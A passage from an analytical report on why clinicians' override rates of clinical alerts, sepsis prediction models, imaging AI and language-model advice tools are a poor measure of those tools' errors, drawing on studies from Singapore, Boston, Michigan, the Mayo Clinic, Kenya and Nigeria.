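However, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who already received different numbers of reminders, rather than changing how many each received. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable, although the analysis adjusted for how many illnesses patients had. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple account of overload. An earlier review that they cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

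### Dismissal as a habit

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied doctors' individual responses to a new rule-based alert about whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Over 20 months at a Singapore hospital campus, the alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of the alerts in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

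Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score, H, which starts at 0 and changes after every alert:

new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if the doctor answered it, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65, and one answer then lowers it to 0.59. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The analysis compared doctors with their own records, so a general dislike of alerts among some doctors would not explain the result.

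Habit is a plausible explanation, but the score is based entirely on earlier dismissals, and a doctor may have the same good reason each time. The alert reappeared whenever a doctor opened the chart until someone answered it, and each patient triggered about 35 alerts on average. A doctor who opens a chart to read a blood result and already knows why the patient has a catheter can sensibly close the alert in a second. These repeats inflate the override rate, as postponed alerts do.

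Ancker and colleagues found little sign that new reminders lost their effect over the months, which seems to conflict with the idea that overriding becomes a habit. But their analysis averaged responses across many patients, while the Singapore doctors often saw the same alert for the same patient. Repeating an alert for one patient may matter more than how long the alert has been in use.

Interviews suggest that doctors can dismiss alerts quickly without being fatigued. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many said they could recognise an alert from its title or colour and did not feel fatigued by dismissing it. Some alerts they closed quickly had still made them think. Others felt fatigued by alerts they did read, because working out the right response took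 so much effort. Using override rates to measure fatigue would wrongly classify the first group as fatigued and could miss the second.

### A rise after one year

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) is a rare study of the override rate over time without a major change to the software. It followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for 18 months after the launch of a new record system. The system's rule-based drug alerts appeared as a line of text under the order, with no pop-up, and an alert counted as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged.

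The override rate was 61.9% overall, and its trend turned upwards at month 12. On average, doctors' rates were 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among trainees and among doctors who received more alerts. Staff turnover can't explain the increase, because the analysis included only doctors who wrote orders in every month.

Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year of use, doctors may have become both familiar with the system and tired of it. But nobody checked whether the overrides were appropriate. The supplier updated the alert database every month, and the number of alerts also rose after the first year. Some of the new alerts may have been worse, in which case part of the rise in the override rate was a sign of a real problem with the system.

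### The reasons clinicians record

When a hospital asks clinicians why they overrode an alert, a specific reason can expose a fault, as the angry comments at Partners showed. Most recorded reasons are much less helpful for separating these explanations.

At the two Saudi hospitals, doctors had to choose from a menu whenever they overrode an alert. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of 4.2 million overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%. The second option records only that an override took place, so about four in five overrides came with no explanation. Doctors could also type a reason, but few did, and many of those typed meaningless strings. Only about one override in 1,000 came with a readable comment, and some of those comments were no more informative than "allowed by doctor".

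Clinicians don't always know which option to choose from the menu. One of the Australian junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that "you just choose something that makes sense".

A plausible reason for overriding an alert can also be wrong. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The clinician overrode the alert on the grounds that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but the patient then developed a rash.

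The menu of override reasons may also lack the most useful answer. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Alabama. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Their most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

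According to the hospital's drug administration records, the patient had received the same drug before in 70% of the alerts, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy went on file. Earlier use is a good reason to check whether the alert was needed, though it does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug. None of the nine override reasons that Masud and colleagues list mentions earlier use of the drug.

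## Which failures leave the override rate unchanged?

Clinicians can only override recommendations that appear. If an alert stops firing for patients who need it, the log shows no overrides or acceptances for them, and the hospital calculates its override rate from the remaining alerts. The error rate in the override equation is the share of shown recommendations that are wrong, so a tool could miss most of the patients it is supposed to find and still have an error rate of zero.

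### Two alerts that went quiet

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman et al., 2016) describes four faults in rule-based alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two of them stopped alerts from appearing.

One of these failures involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the reminder rule still checked for code 40.

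Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the reminder still fired for them, but it never fired for patients who started later. The fault had no effect in the first year, because no new patient had taken the drug long enough to need the reminder. After that, the number of reminders slowly fell as the earlier patients stopped taking the drug. Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients while he was demonstrating the software. The team fixed it the next day.

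Wright and his colleagues estimated the loss by fitting a linear model to daily firings from before and after the fault and projecting it across the period in between. The model predicted 33,293 firings, but the reminder fired only 23,519 times, so about 9,774 firings (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the reminder could fire repeatedly for the same patient.

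The study gives no override rates, but they probably could not have exposed this fault. The reminders that still appeared followed the rule correctly, so doctors had no new reason to reject them.

The other missing alert prompted clinicians to order a lead test, which Massachusetts law requires regularly, for children aged 23 to 29 months with no result from the previous six months. In 2009, apparently by accident, someone added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking status. Neither condition listed any values to match, so both were always false and the alert could not fire. Over 850 days, the hospital lost an estimated 176,708 alerts, or about 208 a day. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working.

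After finding the amiodarone fault, the researchers plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts, and only then noticed the gap. Someone had already removed the two conditions in 2011 without recording the change, so we don't know whether anyone had spotted the problem. The team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

During those 850 days, the alert had no override rate because it never fired. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would probably have left it off the list. Losing an alert can also make a pooled rate look better. In the earlier pooling example, where one alert has an override rate of 95% and the others 75%, the pooled rate would fall from 76% to 75% if the first alert disappeared, even if patients needed it.

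### Why surplus alerts are easier to notice

The hospital's other two faults produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, reminders appeared for patients they didn't apply to. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. Many users reported the problem immediately.

The remaining fault began when a server restarted and a drug-classification service stopped recognising antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent blood clots. An alert recommending these drugs then fired for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. Users began reporting the problem almost at once, but the teams took 19 days to find and fix the cause.

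| Fault | Difference from expected firings | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Amiodarone reminder, changed drug code | 9,774 too few | over 3 years |
| Lead-test reminder, accidental conditions | 176,708 too few | 850 days |
| All reminders, software upgrade | 859,182 too many | a few days |
| Antiplatelet reminder, failed drug classification | 69,592 too many | 19 days |

A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby knows that something is wrong. To notice a missing reminder to test a child for lead, a doctor would have to remember that the alert exists, know that the child qualifies, and not assume that a colleague has already ordered the test. Reminders are most useful to doctors who have forgotten something, and those doctors are the least likely to notice a missing one.

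The surplus alerts could also have changed the override rate. If the expected antiplatelet alerts were all correct, about 74% of those that fired during the fault were wrong. If clinicians override 60% of wrong alerts and 10% of correct ones, the override rate would have risen from 10% to 47%.

Four faults at one hospital are too few to show how often either kind goes unnoticed, and these two surges were unusually large. Smaller excesses of alerts can also persist, as with the faulty digoxin and carvedilol alerts that override comments revealed. The paper is also inconsistent about how the surges were found, crediting firing data in the methods section and users in the results.

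Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software at US hospitals. Twenty-seven said their organisation had experienced a malfunction. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites, while reports on the software's performance had revealed them at only six. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey could not count faults that nobody had found. If hospitals rely mainly on user reports, missing alerts are probably undercounted.

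### Sepsis cases without an alert

A machine-learning model can miss patients even when its software is working as designed. The best-studied example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record software. The model's first version combines data from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

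With the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the hospitalisations divide as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached the alert threshold | 843 | about 6,100 |
| Score stayed below it | 1,709 | about 29,800 |

Clinicians can override alerts only for patients in the top row. About 88% of those alerts were false alarms, and a high override rate might have drawn attention to them. But two-thirds of the sepsis cases are in the bottom row, where there were no alerts to override.

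Suppose clinicians override 60% of false alarms and 10% of correct alerts, and the overall override rate is 54%. If a data fault then removed half of all alerts at random, the share of sepsis cases the model misses would rise from 67% to about 83%. The override rate would still be 54%, because the remaining alerts would include the same proportion of false alarms.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis patients Epic's model missed still received timely antibiotics. The remaining patients, roughly 680, had neither an alert nor timely treatment. The model did flag another 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time, so it caught about one in five of the patients without timely treatment.

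### Epic's reply

In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic emphasised those 183 patients, arguing that the model would probably have identified them in real-time use. It also objected that the study had left out the tuning that should come before deployment and that the low threshold produced more false positives, and said its customers could see the full formula. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

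The objection about the threshold is a reasonable reply to the complaint about false alarms, but it does not address the missed cases, because a higher threshold could only leave more sepsis patients without an alert. The AUC of 0.63 also does not depend on the threshold, since it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

A higher threshold would probably have lowered the override rate too. Suppose it cut the alerts to 2,000, of which 500 were correct. If clinicians behaved as before, the override rate would fall from 54% to 47.5%, while the share of sepsis cases missed would rise from 67% to 80%. Clinicians might prefer this setting, and it might be the right choice for a busy ward, but the override rate would not reflect the additional missed cases.

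### A surge during the pandemic

The same model later produced a surge in alerts that staff did notice. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

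The study did not measure accuracy, so the surge may not mean the model had become worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker. As with the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert, extra alerts alone would not have changed the override rate. A rise in that rate could have come from false alarms or from nurses who had no time for correct alerts. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so an alert could correctly identify a very sick COVID-19 patient and still recommend unsuitable steps.

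### When the model learns from clinicians

Models learn from labelled examples, and the labels often come from clinicians' past decisions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 validation, explains that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis. Epic set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, but Singh points out that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

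When nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital never bills for it, so the training data count the patient as a case without sepsis. If this happens often to patients with similar symptoms, the model learns to give them low scores. When another such patient arrives, the clinician doesn't suspect sepsis and the software doesn't produce an alert. The two appear to agree, but the model has copied the clinicians' earlier mistake.

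The model can also learn the opposite mistake. If clinicians often diagnose sepsis in patients who have something else, the model may learn to flag those patients, and clinicians will tend to accept the alerts. The log then records these errors as acceptances.

Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that he considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. He did not claim that Epic's analysis was wrong.

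Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model relied on actions clinicians had already taken. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, they counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

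| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Before clinicians acted, about 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, almost the same as the 4.9% of all patients who had it.

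Some of the drop came from having less information early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a basic comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent performance probably came from what doctors had already noticed.

Overrides of correct alerts are hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics, which raises the model's risk score and triggers an alert. If the hospital counts an alert as accepted whenever the patient gets antibiotics within a set period before or after it, this alert counts as accepted even though it didn't affect the treatment. If the doctor dismisses the alert because treatment has already started, the log records an override of a correct alert. If both the doctor and the model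 miss a patient's sepsis, there is no alert to accept or override, so neither count changes.

### Errors that clinicians cannot see

A mistake in the record can mislead both the software and the clinician. Suppose a laboratory files another patient's low potassium result in the wrong chart. The software recommends a potassium supplement, and a careful doctor checks the chart, sees the low result and agrees. The doctor has no available evidence that the advice is wrong, and only a new blood test would reveal the mistake, so this is not automation bias.

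The override equation shows what happens to such errors. Let v be the share of recommendations with an error that clinicians can see, and h the share with an error that they can't. Clinicians override the visible errors at a rate dᵥ. The hidden errors look like correct advice, so clinicians override them at the same rate as correct advice, f. The override rate is then:

O = v·dᵥ + h·f + (1 − v − h)·f = f + v·(dᵥ − f)

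The share of hidden errors, h, cancels out. If 5% of recommendations have visible errors, dᵥ is 60% and f is 10%, the override rate is 12.5%. It stays at 12.5% if the share of hidden errors rises from zero to 20%, even though a quarter of all recommendations are then wrong.

Estimates of d from experiments can't reliably correct for this. An experiment with obvious planted errors would measure dᵥ, which is 60% here, but clinicians in this example override only 20% of all wrong recommendations because most of the errors are hidden. If the hospital put 60% into the Rogan–Gladen formula, it would get an error rate of 5%, which leaves out all the hidden errors.

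Real errors rarely divide neatly into those clinicians can see and those they can't. Some are visible to a specialist but not to a new resident, and others become visible once a test result comes back.

### The second version

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022 and let hospitals adjust it using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

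The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the test included only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. That is much higher than the 0.47 in the earlier study, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Across sites, 74% to 87% of the flagged encounters were then false alarms. If clinicians everywhere overrode 60% of false alarms and 10% of correct alerts, the override rate would range from 47% to about 53%, although every site missed 40% of its sepsis cases.

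That 40% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of care, because the model's scores are unreliable then without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If none of them got a useful early warning, the model caught only about 42% of all cases. The study's definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis did not count as missed cases.

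A hospital can look for missed cases without any overrides. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mass General Brigham ran the second version of the model on 198,494 encounters and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one threshold, the model flagged 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The researchers could count missed cases because they compared the scores with what later happened to every patient, including those who scored below the threshold.

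Even so, the number of sepsis cases depended on the definition. The same encounters contained 5,832 cases by the definition used to train the model, 3,881 by a public-health definition and 2,366 by one based on hospital quality reporting.

### A failure in one patient in twenty

An override rate can also hide a failure that does produce overrides, if it affects only a small group. Suppose a tool has an override rate of 12% for all patients. After an update, the rate rises to 30% for a group that receives 5% of the recommendations, perhaps patients on dialysis, and stays at 12% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes:

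0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 12% = 12.9%

If clinicians override 60% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, the error rate in the small group has risen from 4% to 40%. This tenfold increase has raised the overall override rate by less than one percentage point. If clinicians also became slightly more accepting of the advice for all other patients, overriding about 11% of it instead of 12%, the overall rate would not change.

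Pooling all patients makes the change much harder to detect. By the standard sample-size formula, a hospital would need about 21,000 recommendations in each period to detect the overall change from 12.0% to 12.9%. To detect the change from 12% to 30% within the group, it would need only about 77 recommendations for those patients in each period, or about 1,500 across all patients. But the hospital has to know which group to check. If it tested 20 separate groups at the 5% level, it would expect about one false alarm each time it ran the tests, even if nothing had changed.

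Real models vary in accuracy between groups. When Dutta and colleagues tested predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A health network that pooled override rates across its hospitals could miss problems at those hospitals.

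Calculating separate override rates for different groups of patients helps only if the system still issues recommendations for each group. The amiodarone fault affected a clearly defined group, the patients who started the drug after November 2009. If the hospital had calculated a separate override rate for these patients, it would have had no alerts to count.

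## What do overrides look like for risk scores, image readers and language models?

Many newer tools have no pop-up to dismiss, so the hospital has to decide what counts as an override. The definition differs for a sepsis score, a program that outlines kidneys on a scan and a language model that comments on a treatment plan. The tools also differ in how soon anyone can find out whether the clinician or the tool was right.

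### Risk scores

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a machine-learning tool for sepsis from Johns Hopkins. Clinicians can evaluate an alert and confirm or dismiss it. This gives the hospital a much better record than a score displayed in a column, because the clinician's response is about the patient's condition rather than a particular order. A doctor who suspects sepsis but prefers a different antibiotic can still confirm the alert.

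*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital where TREWS was introduced after a rule-based sepsis pop-up. A later study at several hospitals found fewer sepsis deaths, shorter organ failure and more timely antibiotics with TREWS, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. These results are encouraging for the tool as a whole, but they don't show whether the alerts that clinicians dismissed were wrong. A doctor could reasonably dismiss an alert and still be treating the same patient for sepsis later that day.

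The same commentary says that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and it attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. An override rate based only on acknowledged alerts would leave out the other 87%.

Dismissals are also hard to interpret. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed Epic's alerts for several reasons:

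- the alert conflicted with their own assessment;
- they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis;
- the alert interrupted urgent care;
- they were not on the patient's primary team.

Only the first is a disagreement with the model. In the second case, the alert may have been correct but too late to help. Clinicians also complained that they couldn't review the patient's record without leaving the alert. If the software logs every exit as a dismissal, a doctor who leaves to check the chart will look the same in the log as one who ignores the warning.

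Validation studies and nurses' reports instead revealed the known problems with Epic's model: missed cases and a surge in alerts during the pandemic.

### Comparing an image reader with the radiologist's report

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool can simply write a different report. To find these disagreements, the hospital has to compare the two readings. The AI's output is usually already structured, with a finding, its size and its location, but a person or a program has to extract the same details from the radiologist's text. The hospital also needs a rule for what counts as a match, such as how many millimetres two measurements can differ by.

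*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes comparing the AI's results with reports by hand as a fairly common way to monitor these tools, although ten of its interviewees were not monitoring their AI at all. The American College of Radiology has a registry, Assess-AI, to help hospitals track how imaging AI performs in practice.

Comparing the AI's findings with the radiologist's report can produce disagreements that have nothing to do with the AI's accuracy. A radiologist may agree that a tiny nodule is present but leave it out of the report because it needs no follow-up. The program that extracts findings from the report can also make mistakes. If the AI and the radiologist really disagree on 2% of scans, and the program misclassifies 5% of agreements and 5% of disagreements, the hospital would record a disagreement on 6.8% of scans. Almost three-quarters of those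 would be the program's mistakes.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* shows how much the disagreement rate depends on the matching rule. It compared AI output with radiology reports for 650 scans, and counted them as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. They agreed on 16% of scans, disagreed about nodules that might need action on 52%, and had less important differences on the other 32%. The disagreement rate is therefore 84% or 52%, depending on whether the less important differences count.

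A chest radiologist reviewed the 546 scans where the AI and the original report disagreed, and sided with the report in all but two. So a disagreement almost always meant that the AI was wrong by the study's strict standard. However, a review of disagreements can't find nodules that both the AI and the original radiologist missed. The reviewer may also have favoured the report if they could tell which reading came from a colleague.

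*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study of radiologists in Singapore, found that when the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the AI was right more often.

| Readers | Agreement with the AI | Disagreements where the AI was right | Disagreements where the reader was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 84% | 55% | 45% |
| Senior residents | 81% | 63% | 37% |
| Junior residents | 81% | 67% | 33% |

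Consultants and junior residents disagreed with the AI about equally often, but the consultants' disagreements were more likely to reveal an AI error. In about 90% of the disagreements where the AI was right, it had detected a cancer that the reader missed. This was an experiment rather than live monitoring. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, the AI's false alarms would probably make up a larger share of disagreements.

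### Accept, rework or reject

Some image viewers record the radiologist's decision directly. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed. For four of them, radiologists use a viewer with buttons to accept the result, send it to a specialist for rework, or reject it. For another four, imaging specialists check the AI's outlines of organs or blood vessels and correct them where needed. Staff review the output of the other nine, but the software doesn't record a formal response.

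Even when software has a reject button, the reason for a rejection can be unclear. Radiologists typically reject a result because the scan is too noisy to measure, so a rise in rejections might point to a problem with a scanner. They can also use a result without clicking anything.

The rejection rate also depends on the denominator. An algorithm that measures body composition runs about 8,200 times a week because the software processes suitable scans automatically, whether or not anyone wants the result. If the hospital divided rejections by runs, the rate could be tiny even if radiologists rejected most of the results they looked at.

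Cook and colleagues describe several faults, and the hospital found none of them through rejections. In two cases, weekly runs fell to zero. One algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the description that the routing software looked for. The other, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving images because of changes to the hospital's technical systems. The team repaired the first and retired the second because an alternative was already in use.

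A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output. Specialists reported these failures because they had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. The reports seemed unrelated, but an annual review traced many of the failures to large images with thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. In all three cases, radiologists had no result to reject.

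The clicks produced one alarm, when radiologists' recorded responses to the body-composition algorithm suddenly jumped one week. The team found that the algorithm was fine and that a new user had been clicking on its results by mistake while looking for those of a kidney-stone algorithm.

The corrected outlines are probably more useful than the buttons because, unlike a rejection, a correction shows where the AI went wrong and by how much. The hospital saves these outlines for three algorithms and uses the Dice coefficient to measure how closely they match the AI's originals. The coefficient is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes. If the AI and the specialist each mark 100 pixels and have 90 in common, it is 0.9. But a perfect score of 1 could mean either that the AI's outline was right or that the specialist approved it without looking carefully.

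### Red warnings at Penda Health

For AI Consult, Penda's language-model tool, the proxy for an override is a visit "left in red", meaning one that ended with a serious warning still in place. Penda and OpenAI studied the tool together in early 2025. OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

In the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement after it, and the tool barely lowered the "left in red" rate. Penda then began coaching clinicians one on one, appointed colleagues to champion the tool, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with others'. Korom and colleagues report that the rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it.

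Roughly half of that 20-point difference came from fewer visits starting with a red warning, and the other half from clinicians clearing a larger share of them. By the end of the study, 35% of visits with the tool had a red warning at the first check, compared with 45–50% of visits without it. If clinicians with the tool had cleared warnings at the same rate as the other group, they would have left about 30% of visits in red. This split is approximate because a visit can start red in one category and end red in another.

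The high initial override rate coincided with a real fault in how the software delivered its advice. Many clinicians were getting the model's responses too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Staff discovered this only by sitting with clinicians during visits, and engineers then reduced the average response time to under three seconds.

During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged warnings, and red warnings did not always appear, so it is unclear whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

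When warnings did remain red, the clinician was often the one who had made a mistake. Independent physicians found errors in these shares of visits, according to the final colour in each category:

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

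For treatment, a red warning that a clinician left in place was more likely to indicate a clinical error than a false alarm. The 34% error rate in green visits is also worrying, because clinicians had no warning to reject in those visits. For the choice of tests, the colours seem to have been almost unrelated to errors, although few visits ended in red in that category. Researchers could see this weakness only because physicians had also rated visits that ended in yellow or green.

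Clinicians could also give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 12.5% of responses, and 5.5% of those ratings were negative. The negative share was about 13% in the first two weeks, when Penda was still revising the model's instructions, and later settled between 4% and 7%. The ratings may have reflected early problems with the advice, but Penda also used surveys and discussions to learn what to fix. Clinicians reported, for example, that the tool was asking for tests the clinics did not offer.

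### A later trial in Kenya

Agweyu and colleagues tested AI Consult again in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

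The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in only 42. Clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in 232 cases. Even if those included all 42 pieces of bad advice, at least 190 of the rejections (82%) were of advice that the panel considered neutral or better. This is close to the earlier worked example, where 76% of overrides rejected correct advice.

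The panel also judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. At least 289 of these must have come from the 573 cases where clinicians followed the advice only in part, because they rejected it or followed it fully in only 427 cases. A log that records partial compliance as acceptance would not show any of these 289 or more decisions as overrides.

### Good and bad advice in Nigeria

A study at two Nigerian clinics allows a rough estimate of how often health workers reject good and bad advice from a language model. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the study, 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 real patients, then read the model's comments and could revise their plans. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated each patient, so the health workers'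 plans did not affect anyone's care.

The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. The researchers used GPT-5, another language model, to judge whether each recommendation would bring the plan closer to the physician's or move it further away, and whether the health worker had followed it. If recommendations that moved the plan away from the physician's count as wrong and those that moved it closer count as right, the published averages give these rates:

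| Type of recommendation | Ignored when wrong (d) | Ignored when right (f) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 66.5% | 62.7% | 3.8 |
| Prescriptions | 65.0% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Laboratory tests | 54.9% | 51.8% | 3.2 |
| Advice to patients | 88.5% | 66.3% | 22.2 |
| History and examination | 77.2% | 75.7% | 1.5 |

The overall gap is smaller than the earlier working assumption of 10 to 60 percentage points. About 35% of the recommendations were wrong by this measure. If that share doubled to 70%, with wrong recommendations replacing right ones, the share that health workers ignored would rise by only about 1.3 points. The gaps for prescriptions and advice were larger, so a hospital might learn more by tracking each type separately.

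These estimates depend on the physician's plan being right and on GPT-5 sorting the recommendations correctly. The health workers had much less training than doctors, which may have made it harder for them to recognise bad advice.

After each patient, the health workers could report that the model had made an error. They did so in only 0.5% of visits, but 10 of the 18 who answered an exit question said the model's responses contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that workers may have avoided reporting errors because each report required a written explanation. A hospital that relied on such reports would have concluded that the model rarely made errors.

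A change to the plan doesn't always mean that the health worker followed the advice. In one case, the model recommended confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. A later test showed that the patient did have malaria. A log that counted any revision as acceptance would have recorded this mistake as a success for the tool.

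Physicians can also disagree about whether the advice helped. For a selected group of 59 patients, academic physicians who read the notes afterwards found significantly fewer errors in the revised plans, but the physicians who had treated those patients saw no significant improvement. The academic reviewers may have understood long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known things about the patients that were not in the notes. A hospital could therefore get very different error rates for the same recommendations, depending on which physicians it asks.

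### Edits to AI-drafted notes and replies

Language models can draft visit notes and replies to patients' messages for a clinician to check and sign. The closest thing to an override here is an edit. But when a clinician approves a draft without changes, the draft may have been good, or the clinician may not have read it.

Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious mistake. When clinicians read drafts, they edit 60% of those with a mistake and 40% of the others, mostly for style. They never edit drafts they don't read.

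| | All drafts read | All drafts read, errors double | Half of drafts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts edited | 41% | 42% | 20.5% |
| Drafts with a mistake sent unedited, per 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 35 |

The edit rate barely changes when the number of errors doubles, but it halves when clinicians stop reading half of the drafts, and that drop could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model. In both cases, many more mistakes reach patients or their records.

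The amount of text clinicians change in a language model's draft doesn't show how much those changes matter for safety. A doctor can correct "5 mg" to "0.5 mg" by typing two characters, and that could prevent an overdose. Rewriting a greeting takes far more typing and has no effect on safety. Counting changes to drugs, doses, diagnoses and instructions separately from changes in style would be more useful, though it still wouldn't show whether anyone had read the unedited drafts.

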